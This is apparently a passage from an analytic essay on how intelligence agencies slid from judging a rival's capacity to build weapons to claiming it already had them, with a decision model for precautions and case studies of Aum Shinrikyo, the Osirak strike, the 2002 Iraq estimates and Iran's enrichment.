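Some of the missing knowledge was tacit. At the launch of his report, Danzig said that growing bacteria requires "a hands-on feel" (Global Security Newswire, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). The programme's head was trained to work with viruses, which require different skills. The cult's leaders also exaggerated their projects' progress to please its founder, Shoko Asahara, so even an informant close to him might have passed on a false report in good faith.

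The same group did succeed with chemical weapons. Its sarin attacks in Matsumoto in 1994 and Tokyo in 1995 killed 20 people and made thousands ill. Danzig argued that a trained chemist can follow a recipe more reliably than a biologist can, and that the cult could buy suitable equipment on the open market. So the cult's money and determination were not enough to predict which of its programmes would produce a weapon.

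Aum's failure doesn't establish that other groups will fail. Aum was unusually eccentric and was also interested in earthquake machines, and Bleek attributes its failure as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task. He also notes that the cult kept trying after each failure. A failed attempt is evidence that a group wants the weapon, even though it doesn't have it yet.

Estimates do not always overrate a country's progress in turning capacity into capability. Sagan notes that officials in Saddam Hussein's Iraq also exaggerated their progress out of fear, but after the 1991 Gulf War it emerged that Iraq had been much closer to a nuclear weapon than the CIA had estimated. In 2002 the American estimates were too high. Analysts are likely to overrate a country when they can see its means and assume the rest, but they may underrate it when it hides the means themselves.

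### When the risk justifies a precaution

A government that has to decide on precautions needs to know more than whether its rival has a bomb today. It also has to consider whether the rival could get one before anybody managed to stop it. Let *h* be the chance that the rival has the bomb now. Let *a* be the chance that, if it doesn't, it will get one before others can respond. The probability that matters for the decision is then

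*h* + (1 − *h*)*a*.

In an invented case, there is a 5 percent chance that the rival has the bomb (*h* = 0.05). If it doesn't, there is a 10 percent chance that it gets one before anyone can respond (*a* = 0.10). The expected loss if it has or gets the bomb is 100 units. A precaution costs 10 units and would avert 80 percent of that loss.

| Risk taken into account | Probability | Expected benefit | Worth 10 units? |
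|---|---|---|---|
| The rival already has the bomb | 0.05 | 4 | No |
| The rival gets it too soon to stop | 0.095 | 7.6 | No |
| Either of these | 0.145 | 11.6 | Yes |

The precaution is worth taking, although it would not be if the government considered only the 5 percent chance that the bomb already exists. With these costs and losses, it is worth taking whenever the total probability is above 12.5 percent, so a government certain that its rival had no bomb should still take it if *a* were 0.13.

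The calculation assumes that the precaution works equally well against a bomb the rival already has and one it has yet to build, but many precautions don't. A ban on selling centrifuge parts can only prevent or delay acquisition, so in this example it could bring at most the 7.6 units in the second row and would not be worth 10. A shelter protects people whether the rival already has the bomb or builds it later. Anyone who uses the combined risk to justify a measure should therefore check that the measure addresses both parts.

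The result is also sensitive to *a*, so overrating conversion can make a precaution look justified when it isn't. If the true value of *a* were 0.05, the combined probability would be just under 10 percent, the expected benefit would be 7.8 units, and the precaution would no longer be worth taking.

### Whether there is time to wait

The value of *a* depends on two other chances: that the rival starts converting its capacity into a weapon, and that it finishes before anyone can stop it. If it has a 25 percent chance of starting and, having started, a 40 percent chance of finishing in time, *a* is 0.10. The second chance depends on how three periods compare:

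- *conversion*, from the decision to build the weapon until it works;
- *detection*, from that decision until others find out;
- *response*, from then until others can prevent the weapon or protect themselves against it.

If conversion takes longer than detection and response together, others can safely wait for proof, because they will have time to act once they see conversion begin. If it takes less time, they will act too late if they wait. Suppose that a country needs 12 months to build a bomb, that inspectors would notice within two, and that its neighbours would need four more to respond. The neighbours then have six months to spare. If the country expels the inspectors and detection takes ten months, the danger increases even though the country is no closer to a bomb, because its neighbours would now respond two months too late.

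Better monitoring can therefore sometimes replace a burdensome precaution. Governments need to know conversion times for the same reason. "Breakout time", the time a country would need to produce material for one bomb, is an attempt to measure part of a conversion time. But if a few hours of fine-tuning would give a dangerous capability to an AI model whose parameters are public, nobody is likely to notice in time, and nobody can recall the copies. This is one reason some developers build safety margins into their rules.

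Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor in Iraq shows how much can depend on a disputed conversion time. On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli aircraft destroyed the French-supplied reactor before it began to operate. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium. *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005) collects estimates of how much it could have produced. The last column of the table shows how long it would have taken, at each estimated rate, to produce the 5 kilograms needed for the most advanced type of bomb. Iraq may not have been capable of building that type, so the real times would probably have been longer.

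| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7.5 months |

Reiter argues that there was time to wait because, on any of these figures, both detection and the response would have been quick. French technicians worked at the reactor continuously and filed daily reports. To get enough plutonium for one weapon, Iraq would have had to move highly radioactive uranium rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. France could have responded by stopping the fuel supply.

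Critics of the inspections replied that Iraq could keep inspectors out on some pretext. It had done so for a few months in 1980, saying that an Iranian bombing raid had made the plant unsafe. Reiter answers that some French technicians stayed on site throughout and that the inspectors later accounted for all the fuel. This is persuasive if France wanted to stop Iraq and the technicians could stay. If Israel doubted both conditions and believed its own estimate, it could not count on having more than a few months.

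### The costs of acting on capacity

Applied case by case, the timing test can recommend many precautions, most of which will turn out to have been unnecessary. In about 17 out of 20 cases like the invented one, the rival neither has the bomb nor gets it in time. Twenty such precautions would cost 200 units and bring an expected benefit of 232, so the policy is still narrowly worthwhile. If the government had overrated conversion and *a* was really 0.05, the expected benefit would be 156 units, less than the cost. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative* blames exaggerated threats for several costly and ineffective American biosecurity projects after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It adds that exaggeration can limit the use of new technologies in medicine and industry. Repeated false alarms may also make people less willing to act on a true one.

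The claim that "they could have it before we knew" may also become impossible to refute. It remains plausible after inspectors have searched and found nothing, and some people will take the empty search as proof of good concealment. But if finding a weapons workshop would raise the probability of a bomb, searching and not finding one has to lower it. Suppose inspectors would find signs of a weapon 80 percent of the time if there was one, and would raise a false alarm 5 percent of the time if there wasn't. A search that finds nothing then has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 divided by 0.95, or about 0.21, which should lower a probability of 31 percent to about 9 percent.

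A clean search does less to reduce *a*, since a country with no bomb today may still be able to build one quickly. Someone who claims that a country has a bomb may therefore be tempted, when the evidence turns against them, to fall back on the claim that it could get one. Anyone making either claim should say what would count against that particular claim. For possession, that might be a thorough search that finds no bomb, and for rapid acquisition, a slow or failed attempt at one of the remaining steps.

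The most serious objection to treating capacity as possession is that it can give the actor a reason to acquire the capability. A country that stops short of a bomb normally gets something in return. Whitlark and Mehta point out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have renounced nuclear weapons, allows them to enrich uranium, so a country can keep the option of a bomb while avoiding the worst penalties for building one. West Germany used its capacity to bargain hard with the United States over the terms for giving up nuclear weapons. The 2015 nuclear agreement let Iran keep its enrichment technology in exchange for forgoing what it would need for a working weapon. Such bargains work only if other governments treat a country that has stopped short differently from one that hasn't, because a country that expects sanctions or bombing either way has little reason to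 stop.

Whitlark and Mehta expect, however, that lenient treatment will lead more countries to seek the capacity, and they report that Saudi Arabia began to talk of doing so after the Iran agreement. Governments have to weigh that risk against the reason leniency gives latent countries to hold back.

In the formula, the objection means that a precaution can increase *a*. In the invented case, doing nothing has an expected loss of 14.5 units. If the precaution averts 80 percent of the loss and changes nothing else, the remaining loss plus the cost of the precaution is 12.9. But if the rival reacts by speeding up its work, so that *a* rises from 0.10 to 0.20, the total is 14.8, and the government would have done better to do nothing.

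### What the Osirak strike did to Iraq's programme

Supporters and opponents of attacks on nuclear plants still argue about whether something like this happened in Iraq after 1981. Messmer (2024), in *Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran’s nuclear programme*, cites the Osirak strike as a warning about the risks of miscalculation, while others have long cited it as the model of a successful attack.

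Those who consider the attack a success point out that it destroyed the reactor and that Iraq still had no bomb ten years later, when it fought the United States and its allies. Jeremy Tamsett, whose defence of this view Reiter considers the best, argued that losing the reactor forced Iraq to enrich uranium instead of making plutonium, and that Iraq never overcame the difficulties of enrichment.

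Reiter thinks the strike gained little time and may have made Iraq more determined. Inspectors and French technicians would probably have prevented Iraq from using the reactor for a bomb. After the attack, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Saddam Hussein released his leading nuclear physicist from prison to work on it, and the whole effort moved out of the inspectors' sight. By 1990 Iraq had a working centrifuge and secret plans for a thousand, and the physicist expected enough uranium for one bomb by 1993 or 1994. Reiter adds that Iraq had not finished designing a warhead by 1991, so it would probably have had no bomb by then even without the strike.

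Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, drew on new Iraqi sources and concluded that the attack set off a covert weapons programme where none had existed, but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. Despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability ten years later. These findings support Tamsett's view that the technical route became harder and Reiter's view that the long-term danger may have grown.

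In August 1981, the State Department judged that Israel's bombing of the reactor had set Iraq back temporarily but might have increased its interest in getting a weapon, according to an assessment quoted in The Independent's *Israel’s 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam’s nuclear* (2021). The CIA's *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983) called the attack a significant setback that had probably not changed Iraq's long-range nuclear ambitions.

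Nobody can know what Iraq would have done if Israel had not attacked. Iraq was at war with Iran for most of the 1980s and might have expanded its nuclear programme for that reason alone. Some of the evidence is also doubtful, because Reiter relies partly on the memoirs of Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist whom several people with knowledge of the programme have accused of lying or exaggerating.

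How well the case supports the objection about incentives depends on whether Iraq was holding back in 1981. If Braut-Hegghammer is right that there was no weapons programme until the attack, Israel bombed a country that had only a possible route to a bomb and gave it a reason to pursue one. Reiter thinks the programme already existed, citing Hamza's account that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb in breach of the treaty. If so, Iraq was already showing little restraint, and the attack changed how hard it worked on a bomb and how much outsiders could see.

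## From "could" to "has" in estimates of Soviet missiles and Iraqi weapons

In the late 1950s, American intelligence agencies forecast how many intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union would have a few years later. They could see little of what it was building, so they relied heavily on estimates of what its factories could produce. Some forecasts were for hundreds of missiles by the early 1960s, and American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Satellite photographs later showed that the Soviet Union had deployed only a small number.

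A forecast based on factory capacity also assumes something about what the government will order, and in the Soviet case that assumption was wrong. But the dispute was mostly about future missiles. In 2002, American agencies made a stronger claim about Iraq, inferring what weapons it already had from what it could make. The United States invaded five months later and searched the country, so the agencies' reasoning can be checked against what the searchers found.

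*Case Study* (WMD Commission, 2005) reconstructs in detail how the intelligence agencies reached each of their main judgments on Iraq. The presidential commission's members and staff read thousands of pages of documents and interviewed hundreds of current and former intelligence officials.

### What changed in October 2002

The judgments appeared in a National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *WMD in Iraq* says the agencies produced the estimate in three weeks, partly because members of Congress had asked for one, and delivered it ten days before Congress voted to authorise force. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a team of well over a thousand Americans, Britons and Australians, searched for the weapons. *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004) sets out the group's findings. The table compares those findings with the agencies' judgments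 before and during 2002.

| Weapon | Earlier estimates | October 2002 | Iraq Survey Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 10 to 100 tonnes of agent, but no evidence of large-scale production | Probably 100 to 500 tonnes, with production under way | A few old munitions from before 1991, and no renewed production |
| Biological | Iraq could have weapons | Iraq has weapons, and mobile plants to make more | Weapons apparently destroyed in 1991 and 1992, and no mobile plants |
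| Nuclear | No firm evidence that Iraq had restarted its programme | Programme restarted, and a bomb probable within the decade | Programme ended in 1991 |

The agencies did get one thing right, which was that Iraq was building missiles with a longer range than the United Nations (UN) allowed.

They had also distinguished capacity from possession. In 1999 they told Congress that they had no direct evidence that Iraq had rebuilt its programmes since American and British air strikes the previous December, though they thought it likely given Iraq's past behaviour. They added that the UN had assessed that Iraq could restart its chemical and biological programmes within weeks or months. In September 2002 the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) still wrote that Iraq had kept equipment, expertise and ingredients for chemical weapons, but that there was no reliable information on whether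 it was making or stockpiling any. The estimate sent to Congress the next month no longer left that question open.

### Chemical weapons and the gaps in Iraq's accounts

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and sent inspectors to check. Iraq's declarations did not match what the inspectors found. By 1999, American agencies had used these discrepancies to estimate that Iraq held between 10 and 100 tonnes of chemical agents. They added that it "could" make another 200 tonnes from unaccounted-for precursors, the chemicals used to make the agents.

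A discrepancy in the accounts can at most show how much might be left. Iraq might have hidden the missing precursors, but it might also have used, lost or destroyed them. It had secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 without documenting it, so it could not later prove that they were gone.

In 1998, inspectors found Iraqi documents showing that Iraq had used far fewer chemical munitions in its 1980s war with Iran than outsiders had thought. Analysts concluded that Iraq might have more left over. They took the documents more seriously because Iraqi officials would not let the inspectors keep them.

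In October 2002 the lower end of the estimate rose to 100 tonnes, which had been the upper end three years before. The Commission traced the new minimum to the 1999 figures for existing agent and unused precursors. But those figures support that minimum only if Iraq already held as much as the old estimate allowed, or had since turned some of the precursors into weapons. Analysts based the new maximum of 500 tonnes mainly on the size of Iraq's stockpile before the Gulf War and the limited number of weapons it had to deliver the agents, since the 1999 figures add up to 300 at most. Those considerations help to show how much Iraq could usefully have stored, but they are not evidence that it had stored anything.

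The agencies admitted in the estimate that they had little specific information about the stockpile. A month later they wrote that they had almost none on its size, composition or location, and that they had not identified the main production sites. Yet in January 2003 they repeated the figure of 100 to 500 tonnes. A reader who saw only that figure could not have known that it was based largely on what Iraq might have been able to make.

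The claim that Iraq had *resumed* production had a different basis, which was satellite photographs of tanker trucks. The reasoning, as the Commission set it out, went roughly as follows:

1. The photographs showed a distinctive type of tanker truck at suspected weapons sites.
2. Iraq had used such trucks to move chemical weapons in the 1980s, so their presence meant that it was moving chemical weapons again.
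3. The trucks appeared so often that Iraq must already have distributed chemical weapons to its forces.
4. To have done that, it must have resumed production within the past year.

The third and later steps all depended on the second, which was wrong. At the site with the strongest signs of chemical activity, the trucks turned out to be there for ordinary maintenance and supply work. Trucks of this kind could also have carried water or fought fires. The apparent increase in traffic was doubtful too, because American satellites had begun to photograph suspected sites much more often in March 2002, the same month analysts began to notice more trucks. Some of the depots had never been photographed regularly, so analysts had no earlier level of activity to compare with the new pictures. Many analysts did not know that the coverage had changed.

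Reports from people inside and outside Iraq added little. Some sources described large-scale production, but analysts rated none of them highly reliable. One source said that a castor oil factory could be used to make sarin. Analysts knew that castor beans can yield the poison ricin but not sarin, so they decided the source must have meant the factory could make both. Another source claimed that Iraq had built a combined nuclear, biological and chemical weapon. Analysts thought this absurd but kept the parts of his account that seemed plausible.

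The agencies also overestimated what Iraq could do. They said it was expanding its capacity to make chlorine even though imports already met its civilian needs, and took this as a sign of a weapons programme. After the invasion, investigators found a national shortage of chlorine and plants with corroded equipment, many of them running at less than half capacity. In mid-2002 a CIA analyst had told senior officials that Iraq could restart production of chemical weapons in days. The Iraq Survey Group judged that Iraq could probably have made large quantities of mustard agent, which burns the skin and lungs, within three to six months. Significant quantities of nerve agent might have taken up to two years, and would have required imported ingredients that Iraq had apparently not tried to buy in bulk. The two estimates are not strictly comparable, since a country can start on a small scale before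 it produces much, but the difference between days and months still matters to a government deciding whether it can wait.

### Biological weapons and the source called Curveball

American agencies had badly underestimated Iraq's biological weapons before 1991. They thought Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of agent, but in 1995 it admitted to making about 30,000. Analysts therefore had good reason to suspect that it might be hiding more.

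UN inspectors had the same suspicion but described it more carefully. Iraq said that it had made 8,500 litres of anthrax and destroyed all of it. The inspectors calculated that Iraq had had the capacity to make about three times as much, and they could not confirm that all of it had been destroyed. Hans Blix, who led the inspections when they resumed in 2002, told the Security Council that "one must not jump to the conclusion" that the missing weapons existed, though he did not rule it out.

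President George W. Bush said publicly that inspectors had concluded that Iraq had likely produced two to four times the 30,000 litres of biological agents it admitted to, and he called the result a massive stockpile. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out that the inspectors had said only that Iraq might have imported enough growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply, to make that much. Bush's claim assumed that Iraq had imported the medium, used it to grow agents for weapons, and still had them years later.

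The agencies' own move from "could have" to "has" owed more to one person, an Iraqi chemical engineer whom the Americans code-named Curveball. In 2000 he began telling a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile plants. The service passed almost 100 of his reports to the DIA but would not let the Americans question him. Analysts were somewhat cautious about his account at first. In December 2000 they wrote that a single credible source suggested that Iraq had produced biological agents, and that they could not confirm it. By October 2001 CIA analysts judged that Iraq "continues to produce" at least three of these agents. In September 2002 the CIA's director, George Tenet, told senators "we know" that Iraq had developed mobile plants.

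Curveball had invented the story. His former supervisors in Iraq said he had lost his job in 1995, the year he claimed the project began. Travel records showed he was abroad in 1998, when he claimed to have seen an accident kill 12 workers at one of the plants. The CIA could not question him until March 2004, a year after the invasion, and withdrew his reports that May.

There had been warnings. Satellite images showed a wall across the path that he said the mobile plants used. Analysts suggested that it might be a temporary structure that the Iraqis had put up to deceive them. In the autumn of 2002 a representative of the service handling Curveball told a senior CIA officer that he might be a fabricator. CIA officers argued about the warning that December, but it never reached Colin Powell, the secretary of state, who used the story in his speech to the Security Council in February 2003.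 (Tenet and his deputy later said that they did not remember the doubts being raised with them as others described.)

Evidence of capacity made Curveball easier to believe, though it did not cause this mistake. A CIA memorandum from December 2002 listed reasons to trust him, including that American contractors had reproduced the design he described and found that it worked. The working design showed that Iraq could have built such a plant, but it was much weaker evidence that Iraq had built one, because a chemical engineer inventing a plant would probably describe one that worked. The test was almost as likely to succeed if he was lying as if he was telling the truth, so its likelihood ratio was close to one.

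The word "credible" blurred the same distinction. In the October 2002 estimate, the agencies described Curveball as a defector they had judged credible. According to the Commission, they apparently meant only that his account was technically plausible, but an ordinary reader would have taken the word to mean that he was reliable.

The agencies also cited "multiple" sources for the mobile plants. They had roughly 100 reports from Curveball and one each from three other people. The DIA had already issued a notice that one of the three was a fabricator, but had not withdrawn his report. Another took back his story after the invasion.

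The Iraq Survey Group judged that Iraq could have set up an elementary biological weapons programme within a few weeks to a few months of deciding to, because it still had the scientists and some suitable civilian equipment. The group found no sign that Iraq was doing so. The agencies' 1999 estimate that Iraq could restart production within a short time was therefore much closer to the truth than the estimate that replaced it.

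### Aluminium tubes

In early 2001, American agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. They got samples when a shipment was seized on its way to Iraq. CIA analysts concluded that the tubes were for gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. The Department of Energy, which had the government's main nuclear expertise, thought they were more likely for a small artillery rocket that Iraq already made.

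Everyone agreed that the tubes *could* be used in a centrifuge, and the CIA said so when it told senior officials about the disagreement. The Commission found that this consensus led many CIA and DIA analysts to think the tubes showed that Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme. In the October 2002 estimate, most agencies called Iraq's pursuit of the tubes "compelling evidence" of a restart.

But agreeing that something could serve a purpose does not settle what its buyer wants it for. To settle that, the analysts had to compare how well the tubes suited each purpose. The tubes had the same dimensions and alloy as the rocket tubes that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Russia, Switzerland and twelve other countries had also used the alloy in rockets. The match with Iraq's earlier tubes was to be expected if Iraq wanted the new ones for rockets, but would have been a strange coincidence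 if it wanted them for centrifuges.

The tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges. A laboratory that tested them for the CIA found that centrifuges with tubes of that width could enrich uranium, but that a prototype Iraq had built before the Gulf War would have worked four to five times as well. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges made with the tubes to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year, but it was trying to buy enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000. The Department of Energy noted that no country trying to get its first bomb had ever run so many.

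The CIA had reasons to think the tubes were for centrifuges. They resembled some older centrifuge designs, and analysts reasoned that Iraq would build what it could rather than what was best. Iraq had also asked for unusually precise manufacturing, which seemed excessive for a cheap rocket. The Army's conventional weapons specialists agreed with the CIA that the tubes were very unlikely to be for rockets. But they later admitted that they had not known how precisely tubes for the Iraqi rocket, or for comparable American ones, had to be made. The Iraqi rocket was a copy of an Italian one, and a CIA officer suggested getting the Italian specifications. The agency refused in September 2002 because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

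When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, CIA and Army analysts called this a cover story. After that, hardly anything could count against their view that the tubes were for centrifuges, because they could take any evidence for rockets as a sign of how well Iraq was hiding its centrifuges.

The Iraq Survey Group found no nuclear programme that the tubes could have been part of. Some details did not fit neatly with the explanation that they were for rockets. Earlier Iraqi rockets had used less precisely made tubes, and just before the war Iraq was accepting lower-quality tubes from its own factories while still trying to buy better ones abroad. The investigators attributed these inconsistencies mainly to bureaucracy and fear. Engineers whose rockets were inaccurate had tightened the specifications without finding the cause, and some did so to look effective. Iraq also had 500 tons of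 wider aluminium shafts, which would have suited centrifuges better, but it was using them in its rocket programme.

Britain's intelligence committee was more careful with the same evidence. It judged that the tubes would be suitable for a centrifuge with some modification, but noted that it had no definitive intelligence that Iraq intended to use them that way.

### A countdown with no starting date

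The agencies also had trouble estimating when Iraq could have enough material for a bomb. In October 1997 their nuclear specialists judged that producing it would take five to seven years, assuming some foreign help. They had no firm evidence that Iraq had started, but six years had passed since the Gulf War, and they wrote that they could not be certain whether the starting point was in the past or the future.

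Analysts can tell very little about what a country has from a conversion time without a starting date. If Iraq had started in 1991, it could have had the material by 1996, a year before the specialists wrote. If it had started in 1997, the earliest date was 2002. If it had not started, it would remain at least five years away until it did. All three cases fit a conversion time of five to seven years, and only evidence that work had begun could help an analyst choose between them.

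In October 2002 the agencies thought Iraq was unlikely to have a bomb before 2007 to 2009, five to seven years away. They had in effect treated the tubes as the missing evidence that Iraq had started work on one. The State Department's intelligence bureau, which did not believe the tubes were for centrifuges, saw no compelling reason to think that work had begun.

The Department of Energy was less consistent. It rejected the tubes as evidence but still agreed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, citing Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and other dual-use equipment, the movements of former nuclear scientists, and reports that Iraq was seeking uranium from Niger. The uranium reports came from forged documents, and there was no evidence that Iraq wanted the magnets for nuclear work. A department analyst later told the Commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the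 war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding.

Here too, Iraq's capacity was smaller than the agencies assumed. Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president, had ended the programme in 1991, and according to the Iraq Survey Group, the country's ability to restart it had declined ever since. He had tried to keep his nuclear scientists employed, and some people close to him expected him to restart it when UN sanctions ended. But former senior officials told investigators that Iraq could not have restarted the programme in 2002 even if he had given the order.

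### Drones that could carry germs

Iraq's drones are the simplest example of analysts treating a capability as an intention. In October 2002, most agencies judged that Iraq was developing small drones, "probably" to spread biological agents. They also thought Iraq might be planning to use them against the United States, because an Iraqi buyer had tried to get commercial software that included US maps.

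The Iraq Survey Group was told that the mapping software came with the autopilots Iraq had bought for the drones. The drones had the range, payload and guidance to deliver a biological agent, as the agencies had said. But Iraq had designed one for reconnaissance and the other for electronic warfare, and investigators found no evidence that it meant to use either to deliver biological agents.

The Commission thought that the agencies should have called biological attack a possible use, not a probable purpose. A CIA analyst explained that the analysts had discussed only that use because the estimate was about weapons of mass destruction. Leaving out the other uses can easily turn a capacity into a purpose without anyone intending it, because a reader told of only one possible use will naturally assume that the analysts considered the others and rejected them.

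The agencies corrected part of this mistake before the war. By January 2003 they had withdrawn the claim that the software showed an intention to attack the United States, and said only that the software could provide the means to do so.

### How much the inference from capacity explains

Evidence that Iraq could make weapons was not enough on its own to convince the agencies that it had them. They knew about Iraq's scientists, factories and missing precursors throughout the 1990s, but for most of that time they did not claim that it had restarted production. At the end of 2000 they still saw no major steps towards a revived nuclear programme.

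They changed their minds because of new evidence that seemed to show conversion: Curveball's reports, the trucks and the tubes. The Commission blames the biological error mainly on Curveball's reports and the claim of renewed chemical production mainly on the trucks. A truck carrying chemical weapons or a witness who had seen a mobile plant would, if genuine, be direct evidence of a weapons programme. A tube that could go into a centrifuge would not be direct evidence, because the argument about the tubes was itself an argument from capacity.

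Capacity had more influence on the estimated size of the chemical stockpile, since analysts had almost nothing else to base it on. It also made poor evidence about conversion look better than it was. Analysts who already believed that Iraq could build mobile plants found it easy to accept a witness, Curveball, who said that it had. His story then influenced other judgments. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the Commission that he and his colleagues had been "drifting" towards the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme, until Curveball's reports led them to think that if Iraq was making and hiding biological weapons, it was probably doing the same with chemical ones.

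This last piece of evidence also counts against capacity as the main explanation. Without Curveball, the chemical analysts might have lowered their estimate even though they knew all about Iraq's factories.

The Commission put most weight on a presumption about Saddam. He had used chemical weapons, hidden his programmes and obstructed inspectors, so analysts began with the reasonable hypothesis that he still had weapons. Over time they stopped testing it and began to demand proof that he did *not* have them. CIA nuclear analysts said that only specific information from a very well-placed and reliable source could have persuaded them that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme. In twelve years the agencies produced no paper on whether Saddam might have destroyed his weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Commission Slams WMD Intelligence* (2005) reports that the Senate Intelligence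 Committee had also found in 2004 that a presumption of hidden weapons skewed the estimates and led analysts to dismiss contrary evidence.

The presumption supported the inference from capacity, because the step from having the means to having weapons looks much smaller to someone who is sure that the owner of the means wants weapons and is good at hiding things. Analysts filled in the missing premise about conversion with their beliefs about Saddam's character.

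Analysts were right about much of Saddam Hussein's character. He wanted to make weapons of mass destruction again, but only after UN sanctions were lifted, and he thought being caught with weapons would keep the sanctions in place. He also feared Iran and did not want to reveal that he had no such weapons, so he behaved suspiciously even though they were gone. He kept the secret so well that his own generals were surprised when he told them in late 2002. Before the war, one American source had suggested that Iraq would never admit to having no such weapons, because in the Middle East the admission would amount to suicide. Since a leader might obstruct inspectors to hide either weapons or weakness, Iraq's obstruction was weaker evidence of weapons than it seemed.

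Political pressure is another possible explanation. The Commission found no evidence that pressure had changed any analyst's judgment, but added that the agencies' environment did not encourage scepticism about the accepted view. Three Democratic senators disagreed, saying that officials had pressured analysts by repeatedly asking them to revise their work. Analysts may also have had their own reasons to assume the worst. Shlomo Brom, a retired Israeli general who criticised his country's similar mistake about Iraq, argued that an analyst who gives a grim warning will be a hero if it comes true and will hardly be blamed if it doesn't.

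Two other cases that the Commission examined suggest that knowing what an actor could do is a poor substitute for seeing what it is doing. American agencies judged correctly that Libya was trying to enrich uranium. They had penetrated the network of the Pakistani official A. Q. Khan, which supplied nuclear equipment, so they had evidence of what Libya was doing. Even then, they somewhat overestimated its ability to produce nuclear weapons. Before the 2001 invasion of Afghanistan, they underestimated how far al-Qaeda's biological research had advanced.

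### What the public heard

These judgments had lost most of their qualifications by the time they reached the public. The Carnegie Endowment counted 40 caveats in the parts of the October 2002 estimate that the government declassified after the war, including 15 uses of "probably". Officials usually left them out. In the secret version, the agencies wrote "we assess" before the judgment that Iraq had begun making chemical agents again. The version published before the war omitted those words and presented the judgment as fact. It also attributed the doubts about the tubes to some "specialists", although whole agencies had dissented.

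Some of the president's statements distinguished capacity from possession. On 2 October 2002, Bush said that Iraq had the scientists and facilities to build nuclear weapons and was seeking the materials. Five days later he said that it could have a bomb in less than a year if it managed to produce, buy or steal a lump of highly enriched uranium a little larger than a softball. This was a claim about latent capacity. Like ElBaradei's remark about the 40 countries with nuclear know-how, it depended on having fissile material, a condition that is easy to forget. On 31 December he said that he did not know whether Saddam had a nuclear weapon. But on 17 March 2003, on the eve of the invasion, he told Americans that intelligence left "no doubt" that Iraq continued to possess some of the most lethal weapons ever devised.

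The last statement also covered chemical and biological weapons, about which the agencies had claimed high confidence. The president overstated his agencies' conclusions, which already went far beyond their evidence.

### Capacity and intent in place of the missing weapons

In October 2003 David Kay, who was leading the search, told Congress that his team had not yet found any stocks of weapons. The Iraq Survey Group's final report a year later confirmed that there had been none. It also described the expertise and equipment that Iraq had kept, and Saddam's wish to start again once sanctions had ended. Defenders of the case for war could now cite these findings to argue that little had changed, since Iraq had both the ability and the intention to get the weapons.

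Before the war, evidence that Iraq could make weapons was used to show that it had them. Once it was clear that Iraq did not have them, its capacity and intent could be used to argue that the difference between being able to make weapons and having them hardly mattered. But capacity and intent cannot make the October 2002 estimate correct, because the agencies had written that Saddam probably had at least 100 tonnes of chemical weapons, not just that he wanted them and could make some within months.

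A better version of the defence gives up the claim that Iraq had the weapons and argues that its capacity and intentions were dangerous enough by themselves to justify a war. That is a claim about how to act, and the Iraq Survey Group's findings give it some support. By 2000 Saddam had found ways around many of the sanctions and was earning large sums outside UN control. If the sanctions had collapsed, he would have had money, some of the necessary scientists and nobody watching him.

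But a case for war on those grounds has to show that there was no time to wait, and the same findings make that hard to show. Iraq would have needed months to produce mustard agent in quantity, and probably years to get a nuclear weapon. UN inspectors had been back in the country since November 2002. They had found that one of Iraq's new types of missile broke the UN's limits, and Iraq had begun destroying those missiles on UN orders in the weeks before the invasion. A supporter of the war could reply that inspections would not have lasted, since Iraq had made them impossible in 1998. That might have justified a long-term effort to keep inspectors in Iraq and repair the sanctions. It is much more doubtful that it justified an invasion in March 2003, because the argument for acting so soon rested largely on the belief that Iraq already had the weapons.

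## How close to a nuclear weapon counts as having one

Iraq had no nuclear weapons programme in 2003, so nobody had to decide how far along a programme must be before it counts as having a bomb. That question became urgent with Iran in June 2025. Iran had enough highly enriched uranium for about ten bombs if it were enriched a little further, yet American intelligence agencies had judged three months earlier that Iran was not building one. Both could be true, because a bomb requires much more than uranium, and a government has to decide to build it.

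### From enriched uranium to a weapon

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the type of atom a uranium bomb needs, and almost all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 by removing other atoms. Natural uranium has about 142 other atoms for each atom of uranium-235. Uranium enriched to 5 percent, roughly the level of ordinary reactor fuel, has 19, and uranium enriched to 20 percent has four. At 60 percent there are two for every three atoms of uranium-235, and at 90 percent, the usual level for weapons, there is one for every nine. A country that has enriched uranium to 60 percent has therefore done nearly all the work of enriching it to the level used in weapons.

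A country that has enriched enough uranium for a weapon may still be some way from having one. Centrifuges enrich uranium as a gas, so the country has to turn the gas into metal and shape the metal into a core. It also needs a warhead that will start the chain reaction at the right moment. Engineers can test a design "cold", without fissile material and so without a nuclear explosion, or "hot", with a real device. Technicians then assemble the core and the other components. To be deliverable, the weapon must also fit on a missile or an aircraft, survive the journey and go off at the target.

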